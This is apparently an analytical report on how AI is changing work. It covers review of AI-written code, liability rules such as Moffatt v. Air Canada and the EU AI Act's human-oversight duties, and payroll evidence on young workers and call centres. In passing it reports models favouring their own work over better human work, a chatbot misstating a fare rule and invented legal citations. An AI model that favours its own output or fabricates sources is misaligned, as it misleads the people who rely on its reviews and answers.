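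Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, but they did not go through more rounds of correction. Among changes that got a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the surge, at least 114 hours at the worst point and at least 73 hours in 2026. The overall average looked better by 2026 mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

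The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After controlling for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that those who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely than others to follow them with a bug fix. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the missing human review was unnecessary, because reverts don't capture slow damage to the code, failures that customers notice, or code that nobody in the company understands any more.

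This company responded to the same pressure differently from the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data. Woodruff had argued that most teams approve AI-written code without reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing that reviewers at the firms in that data wrote more comments. Firms that pay to monitor their engineers may be unusually careful, and a firm with a target for the number of merged changes has a reason to merge them quickly.

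### What happens to the code itself

Studies of whole projects can detect some of the damage that builds up slowly. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from agents with similar projects that did not. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36 per cent and added lines by 77 per cent. In 117 projects that had already used AI code editors, commits rose by 3 per cent and added lines fell by 6 per cent, and neither change was clearly different from zero. The second group was more popular and busier, so its maintainers may have had more trouble handling what the agents produced.

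The code became harder to maintain in both groups. A program that scans code for likely faults gave about 18 per cent more warnings. A score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39 per cent, after allowing for the projects' size. In the second group, that score had already begun to rise two months before the projects adopted their first agent, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their matched projects were not a perfect comparison.

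A project that is harder to follow also needs more human effort later, or a better AI to read it. In a controlled experiment cited by He et al., however, programmers who later extended code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. The experiment tested AI-assisted programming rather than autonomous agents, so both results may be right.

### How much review AI has taken over

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 78 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and managers, described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), found that 45 per cent saw review as the biggest bottleneck. In the same survey, 47 per cent said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 26 per cent were very confident that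 they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI review paid for this survey and has a reason to stress the problem.

AI review has spread quickly, but it has replaced less human review than the adoption rate suggests. According to Woodruff, 79 per cent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's update had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing.

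The companies that develop AI have gone furthest in using coding agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's products, and each engineer shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's leadership put Claude's share at more than 90 per cent when scripts and experimental code are included. At that rate of output, engineers have far less time to read each line.

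The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16 per cent to 54 per cent after the company began using an AI reviewer on its own code, according to Interview Kickstart's *Claude Code Now Uses AI Agents to Review Pull Requests*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the AI catching a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer who wrote the change said afterwards that they would not have spotted the problem.

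An automated reviewer now checks every change at Anthropic before it can merge. The company examined past failures of its website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so AI adds something to human review. The finding does not measure how many bugs people catch that the AI would miss, which a company would need to know before removing human reviewers. Two AI systems may also share blind spots, and Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

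Human reviewers may be losing the knowledge that makes them useful. Anthropic reports that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in Claude Code sessions, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. If most reviewers are useful because they know the code from writing it, fewer of them will have that advantage in a few years.

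Under Anthropic's current guidance, *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change on their own, and the person responsible for that part of the code normally has to approve it. Other organisations disagree about whether human approval is necessary. OpenAI and StrongDM, a security software company, have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, require a person to review every change, partly because someone must be responsible for it.

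## Legal responsibility and the need for a human reviewer

Debian and OWASP want a person to approve each change partly so that somebody is responsible for it, and that reason applies whether or not people spot more bugs than software does. If other organisations reason the same way, people could keep tasks that AI performs equally well.

A company can take responsibility for work without having a person check each piece. Software can catch some errors, the company can be sued under its own name, and the company or its insurer can pay for the damage. Responsibility therefore keeps a person in the task only if a rule requires one, or if errors would cost the company more than paying someone to catch them.

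A rule that a lawyer must sign a court filing applies however good the software gets, until somebody changes it. Liability is also a reason to employ a human reviewer, because it makes errors expensive, but that reason weakens as the error rate falls.

### When skipping review pays

Suppose an AI agent gets 2 per cent of refund decisions wrong, and having a person check a decision costs $6. Checking 100 decisions costs $600 and catches two errors, if the reviewer misses nothing. That is $300 per error, so the company saves money by skipping review if an error costs it less than that.

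Real reviewers miss things, and the company doesn't always bear the whole loss. Let p be the error rate, c the cost of a check, d the share of errors that the check catches, s the share of the loss that falls on the company, and L the loss per error. Without review, errors cost the company psL per decision on average. With review, the cost is c + p(1 − d)sL. Skipping review is cheaper when

L < c / (p × d × s).

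| Situation | Skipping review pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| 2% errors, $6 check that catches everything, company bears the whole loss | $300 |
| The check catches only half the errors | $600 |
| A better model makes errors in 0.5% of decisions | $1,200 |
| The vendor's indemnity covers half of each loss | $600 |
| Software prepares the case, so a check costs $2 | $100 |
| Better model, half the errors caught and half the loss covered | $4,800 |

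When an AI vendor indemnifies a customer, it promises to cover the customer's losses. This moves part of the cost of errors to the vendor, which then has more reason to prevent them. Insurance works differently, because premiums have to cover the claims over time. A company gains little by reviewing its AI's work if its premium is the same either way. But if the insurer requires human review, the company faces something close to a legal rule.

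A company that has seen only a few errors can also underestimate the average loss. If 99 errors in 100 cost $10 each and the other costs $50,000, the average is about $510 and review is worth its cost. But a manager who has seen twenty errors has probably seen only $10 ones.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

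In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

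The airline was held responsible and had to pay, but the ruling gives it little reason to put a person in each conversation. If 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers caused a loss like Moffatt's, and every misled customer claimed and won, the average cost would be C$16 per answer, enough to justify a C$6 human check. If only one in ten claimed and won, the average would be C$1.62 and the check would cost more than it saved. Most people would probably not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, though publicity and the time staff spend on complaints add to the cost of errors.

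Air Canada also had a cheaper remedy. An employee told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, and one correction fixes the answer for every later customer. The chatbot was probably of an older type, because Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI can make a new mistake in each conversation, so its mistakes are harder to correct permanently. People make such mistakes too. Moffatt had phoned the airline before flying, and there was no evidence that the employee who took the call had explained whether customers could apply after travelling.

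Some lawmakers want to require companies to give customers access to a person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two US senators introduced in July 2025, would let callers ask for a transfer to a human agent in the United States. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance gives consumers a right to human help when a seller uses online tools such as chatbots, with national rules due to apply from June 2026. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, does less for customers. Its transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Authorities began to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

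A right to reach a person protects only as many jobs as are needed to serve the customers who use it. If a fifth of customers asked for a person, a customer service centre could comply with roughly a fifth of its staff, or somewhat more if those customers had harder problems than the rest.

### Lawyers who have to check their sources

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. According to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law*, the case became so well known that Chief Justice John Roberts lamented such "hallucinations" in his annual report on the federal courts.

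Tools made for lawyers have not removed the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reported that legal research tools gave false answers to at least one in six test questions. Those tools are now out of date, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from Westlaw's publisher (LLRX, *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026). The lawyer seems to have used CoCounsel after August 2025.

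The duty to check a legal document falls on the person who signs it. It doesn't apply to the junior lawyers who used to find the cases and write the first draft, so a firm can meet it by having one partner check what AI has written.

### A randomised trial of legal writing

How much checking such work needs depends partly on how often the tools invent things. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students two tools from late 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, and vLex's Vincent AI, which was built on GPT-4o and looked up legal sources to base its answers on.

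The trial involved 127 second- and third-year students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, who did six assignments of the kind junior lawyers get, including analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), the trial's public registration, describes the design. A computer sorted the students into three groups that rotated through the tools, so each student did two assignments with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The students reported their own times. The researchers registered the design in December 2024, about six weeks after the trial's end date, so the registration does little to rule out that they chose measures after seeing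 the data.

The table gives results from the 2025 working paper. The results for work done without AI come from vLex's report of them in *Ready for Primetime*, and the rest come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| | Without AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four assignments that improved | baseline | +8 to 15% | +10 to 28% |
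| Time, on the five assignments that got faster | baseline | −14 to 37% | −12 to 28% |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. The gains came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

The published article measures productivity as the quality grade divided by the minutes taken, and reports gains of 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six assignments. These gains look too large given the changes in quality and time. In the working paper, the best case for o1-preview would be 28 per cent higher quality in 28 per cent less time, which is 1.28/0.72, or a gain of 78 per cent. Yet the working paper reports gains of up to 140 per cent, probably because the researchers averaged each student's ratio,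 and a few students who reported finishing very quickly can pull up such an average. The separate figures for time and quality are a better guide.

The hallucination counts are small. If o1-preview and unaided students were equally prone to hallucinations, 15 cases would still split 11 to 4 or more unevenly about one time in eight. The difference between Vincent and no AI is a single case. The result is consistent with the idea that a tool that looks up sources invents fewer of them, but the counts are too small to establish this.

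The 127 students completed about 254 assignments in each condition. If each hallucination had occurred in a different assignment, about 4.3 per cent of those written with o1-preview would have contained one, against 1.2 per cent with Vincent and 1.6 per cent without AI. At $5,000 per error, a perfect check would be worth $217 per document with o1-preview, $59 with Vincent and $79 without AI. Courts don't fine lawyers for every false citation, but losing a case or a client can cost far more than the fine. By this estimate, checking is worth less when a tool makes fewer errors, but unaided work needs checking too.

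The students didn't have to answer to a client or a judge, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer would. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show what the students added.

### Who pays when software does harm

A programmer who approves a change is usually responsible to an employer or a project, while the company is responsible to everyone else. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), increases the company's liability. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software.

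Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve code, and it makes such approval less useful as a defence. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. A record of human review can help a company under that test even if the reviewer caught little. Under the directive, liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so review helps only by preventing harm. Companies then have less reason to employ a reviewer for the sake of the record, and more reason to use whatever catches the most defects, which may be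 another program.

Most errors in the three kinds of work fall outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. A customer in Moffatt's position would get nothing from it. ActuIA adds that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. This makes s close to zero in the break-even formula, so the bank has little financial reason to check the agent's work unless customers leave. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so Debian's approval rule is the project's own choice.

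The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the proposal to be revived and centre-right members objected.

Another EU law gives software companies a reason to keep people who understand their code. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw and send a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A team that has approved a year of AI-written changes without reading them would struggle to meet those deadlines, unless its AI could explain the code.

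### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closest to a general rule that a human must be involved. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to allow people to oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

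These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

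The listed areas do not include answering routine customer questions, writing advertisements or writing ordinary code. The AI job interviews that Jabarian and Henkel studied would probably count as high-risk in the EU, because they are part of recruitment. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Certain police and border uses are exempt from this rule. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises. The person overseeing it would check whether the results as a whole met a set standard of equality, not examine individual decisions.

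### Approval without checking

A required reviewer may approve everything without reading it. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a reviewer who does this with 100 decisions a day is right about 98 times. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, they let through about one error every ten working days. The employer can hardly tell this reviewer from a careful colleague by looking at results, and the careful colleague is slower.

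*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust a system more as it becomes more accurate, and then notice fewer of its failures. Article 14 of the Act mentions this tendency, known as automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an IAPP article, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

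Skilled people can also do worse with AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Schwarcz and colleagues at Minnesota published a second trial, with about 100 law students, in April 2026. Stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, from AI and the Future of Law, lists fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI as possible reasons. The consultants Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied had also accepted a fluent but wrong answer. At the company He and colleagues followed, human reviewers approved about half of all code changes without comment.

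An employer can test reviewers by planting known errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures. Without such a test, the employer doesn't know d, the share of errors its reviewers catch. If d is near zero, the employer still has someone to blame for a bad decision, but the customer is hardly any safer.

### One reviewer for many cases

Even careful review may need few people, because a company can send its reviewers only the cases where an error would be expensive. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 refund decisions a month and gets 2 per cent wrong. An error costs $50 in 9,000 of the decisions and $2,000 in the other 1,000. Checking every decision would cost $60,000 and prevent $49,000 of losses. Checking only the 1,000 high-cost decisions would cost $6,000 and prevent $40,000. If a check takes ten minutes, one person could do those 1,000,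 while checking every decision would take about ten people.

Responsibility has preserved the role here, but most of the jobs are gone. The person who remains may be worth more to the company than any of the ten was, so AI complements that person and replaces the others. Something similar can happen under a strict rule. A lawyer must still sign each filing, but can sign more in a week if AI drafts them and marks the citations that need checking.

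Very little direct evidence shows how liability affects companies' use of AI. The trials with writers, support staff and programmers did not vary who would pay for an error. When Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank partly or wholly reversed their plans, they cited quality and business factors they had overlooked, not legal claims. Gao and Huang's argument that liability holds back replacement is plausible, but the cases and statutes show only that companies can be made to pay, and the amounts are often small.

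Some EU countries adopted the Product Liability Directive on time and others were late. Researchers could compare how software companies review AI-written code in the two groups, much as they compare teams in a staggered rollout. But many of these companies sell across the whole EU and probably prepare for the strictest country they sell in, which would hide part of the directive's effect.

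## Hiring, pay and employment since the tools arrived

Liability, the cost of review and customer demand for more output all affect how many people a company employs, and payroll records show their combined effect. Unlike the trials, these records can show whether companies later hired fewer people, dismissed more, or won enough new business to need all their existing staff.

A lot else changed in the same years, though. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Managers had got used to staff working from home, which made it easier to give the same work to someone in another country. All of this affected programmers, marketers and support staff more than nurses or electricians, just as AI would.

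Researchers usually compare employment changes in jobs where AI can do much of the work with changes in jobs where it can't. These two groups are less alike than teams in a staggered rollout at one company, and higher interest rates alone could have made their employment trends diverge. Brookings, an American think tank, considers research on AI and the demand for labour inconclusive so far, and notes that most of it compares trends across occupations ranked by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do. A job can score high on exposure even if the employer uses no AI.

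### Freelance work, where a client can switch at once

The first clear losses of work and pay appeared on websites where clients hire freelancers for single jobs. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on one large platform. After ChatGPT's release, people in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than freelancers in other fields. The release of AI image generators had similar effects on designers.

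*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, 2025) counted job posts instead of following people. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. The two studies' estimates differ so much partly because a freelancer who loses writing jobs can take other work, while a count of writing posts includes the whole loss.

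The posts that remained were for more complex work and paid more. Some of the rise in average pay may come only from low-paid jobs disappearing. If a platform has ten jobs at $50 and ten at $200, and clients give half of the $50 jobs to a chatbot, average pay rises from $125 to $150, though no freelancer earns more for any job.

Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT could replace each skill or would complement it. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below its earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine learning programmers grew by 24 per cent. Demand for novices fell even among the skills that ChatGPT complements.

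The evidence on programming is mixed. Qiao and colleagues found that web developers gained work after ChatGPT's release, while Demirci and colleagues found fewer job posts for coding. All the studies found that writers and translators lost work. They all cover the early reaction to ChatGPT, when it wrote much worse code than current models do.

Replacement showed up first in freelancing, partly because clients can cut back faster than employers. A client who buys one article at a time can replace the writer by not posting the next job, and owes no notice or severance pay. An employer that loses a fifth of its staff each year, and shrinks only by not replacing them, needs about seven months to cut its workforce by 12 per cent. Freelance clients have also already described the task in writing, which is most of the work of prompting a chatbot.

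Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more than the rest. This seems to conflict with the idea that AI spares experienced people, unless their protection comes from knowing a particular employer. A top-rated freelancer writes better than others but may know nothing about the client's products or customers, so a client who uses AI instead loses little contextual judgement.

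### Young workers in American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on employees comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed its monthly records of millions of workers, and they revised the paper in August 2026 with data up to June. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

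The 19 per cent gap reflects both a fall in young workers' employment in the more exposed group and a rise in the less exposed group. The summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed group. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the more exposed group was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group. If it had stayed flat, the gap would still have been 9 per cent.

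The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving, and it has not shown up in base pay. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds the same split among software developers and customer service representatives. In both occupations, employment of young workers fell while that of older workers held steady or grew.

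Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced staff. This is the part of the study closest to the complement-first claim. The study also finds that employment fell for young workers in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice.

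AI would produce this pattern if it replaced textbook knowledge and made experience more valuable. But jobs in which people hand whole tasks to AI also tend to be standardised, and companies can send standardised work abroad or automate it with ordinary software, so part of the pattern could have arisen without generative AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and each job's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. By November 2022, employment among young workers in exposed jobs had already lost its pandemic gains, so the later fall took it below its pre-pandemic level.

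Three findings count against a large effect of AI. The gap shrinks when researchers control for education, so part of it may reflect weak demand for young graduates in general. Some of the gap opened before people used generative AI widely. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, so ADP's customers may not represent all employers.

The most useful check compares groups within the same firm. If a company freezes all hiring because borrowing has become expensive, the freeze affects both its young programmers and its young receptionists, so the comparison cancels it out. Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 per cent decline in the November 2025 version of their paper. In the August 2026 revision, the results are in the same direction but depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators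 and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

### Junior jobs at firms that set out to adopt AI

ADP's records show who works where but not which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify those that do. Their data combine LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements for about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. They searched nearly 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then had a language model pick out those that sought someone to bring generative AI into the firm's own work. They classed any firm that posted at least one of these as an adopter.

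That gave 10,433 adopters, or 3.7 per cent of the firms, with about 16 per cent of the jobs. Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gave about the same figure, so a firm's general troubles don't explain the fall. In the May 2026 version, as in ADP's records, the cause was mainly less hiring. Juniors at the adopters were less likely to leave than before.

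Adopting firms average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half are in information or professional services, where the pandemic hiring boom was strong. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for industry-wide changes that affected juniors, and find no sign that juniors at adopting firms are more sensitive to surprise changes in interest rates.

Timing is a bigger problem. Around 400 firms a month posted their first such advertisement through 2024, so many of the firms counted as adopters had not yet posted one when their junior employment began to fall in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger's second analysis aligns firms by the date of their first advertisement. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. But the data end in March 2025, so only the small minority of adopters that advertised by early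 2023 can have been followed for that long.

Hosseini and Lichtinger admit that the fall in junior hiring came early for an effect of automation, which usually takes years. They suggest that employers stopped hiring juniors for work they expected AI to take over, and that hiring may recover if those employers overestimated AI. They can't test this with their data.

The total loss would also be small. Juniors make up about 41 per cent of staff at the average adopter, and adopters have 16 per cent of the jobs in the sample, so a 9 per cent fall in junior jobs at those firms comes to roughly 0.6 per cent of all the jobs. The loss would be smaller if other employers hired some of the people whom the adopters turned away.

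### Danish workplaces that reorganised

The clearest evidence of little change comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI affects strongly, including marketing and IT support. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours through December 2024. Unlike the American researchers, they asked workers directly whether they and their employers used chatbots.

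Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But earnings and recorded hours did not change measurably, either for individual workers or whole workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. Instead, employers changed the mix of tasks, and many workers took on new ones involving AI.

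The estimate is precise and close to zero, so this study probably would not have missed a real effect, as a small study could have. The result also fits what Dillon and colleagues found with Microsoft's office assistant, which saved people time on email without changing the range of tasks they did.

The main objection is that the records stop before coding agents spread, and two years is a short time for a firm to change its staffing. An average over all ages can also hide a fall among the youngest. Early-career employment has declined in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff. If that holds, the decline among young Danes has little to do with their own employer's use of chatbots, and AI alone may not explain the American gap.

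### Graduates, office jobs and pay

Two American studies of new graduates, both published in September 2026, seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors. Graduates from the majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 per cent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

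Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump above the level of earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Counting people who say they want a job but aren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

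The Census figures and the unemployment survey can both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, but the lower pay shows in the Census figures. The survey also reaches few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which supports economists who blame part of the fall in junior hiring on remote work.

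Counts of all office jobs are even harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and its partner RAISE US estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

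The size of the shortfall is calculated by extending the old trend, but office work might not have kept growing at that rate. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when very few firms could have reorganised around it. The researchers themselves list higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

In a 14 October 2026 analysis of the whole American economy, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with the arrival of AI either.

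Yale's result is good evidence against mass replacement so far, but it is compatible with a real loss among the young. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of all workers, an 11 per cent fall in their number would reduce total employment by about 0.2 per cent, which ordinary monthly changes would hide.

Employers could also keep the gain by holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to decide which were exposed. It found no effect on employment but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023. It estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That suggests pay is around 6.7 per cent lower than it would have been, not that yearly raises shrank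 by that fraction.

The loss was largest among low-paid service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and top earners showed no significant effect. This is odd for a technology used mainly in office work. Employers short of staff had given low-paid workers unusually large raises after the pandemic, and the fading of those raises may explain some of the pattern. ADP's records show no comparable change in base pay and the Danish registers show none in earnings, so the evidence for lower pay is weaker than the evidence for less hiring.

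### Call centres in rich and poor countries

The number of call centre workers worldwide has begun to fall. Revelio Labs, which supplied Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries.

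The United States also lost about 130,180 customer service representative jobs, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, according to JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2 per cent over the same year, while overall employment rose by 0.8 per cent.

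Meanwhile, the Philippine industry's contact centre and business process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies have moved support work there for decades, so some of the jobs lost in the United States may have gone to the Philippines. But even if all 60,000 had come from the United States, they would account for less than half of the American fall. Offshoring also can't explain why the world total is shrinking, because moving a job to another country leaves that total unchanged.

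In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to track other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general hiring slump is an unlikely cause. Other possible causes include AI agents, older self-service systems and weaker demand for phone support. Revelio Labs shows only that the fall coincided with the rise of chatbots. Its figures may also miss some workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the company's LinkedIn data overrepresent managers and professionals, and support staff in poorer countries may be less likely to have a profile.

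AI could be helping call centres in the Philippines, because software that improves an agent's English makes it easier to hire that agent from abroad. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that the growth in offshore call centres might be a similar effect. The same software could therefore complement a worker in Manila while helping to replace one in Texas.

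Growth in the Philippines may not last. The industry had planned to reach 2.5 million workers by 2028 but has cut its best case to 2.14 million. The Straits Times interprets the cut mostly as a correction of an ambitious target, which required growth of 9.6 per cent a year, but the industry grew only 3.7 per cent in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring, such as the Keep Call Centers in America Act, could lead clients to postpone new contracts regardless of what happens with AI.

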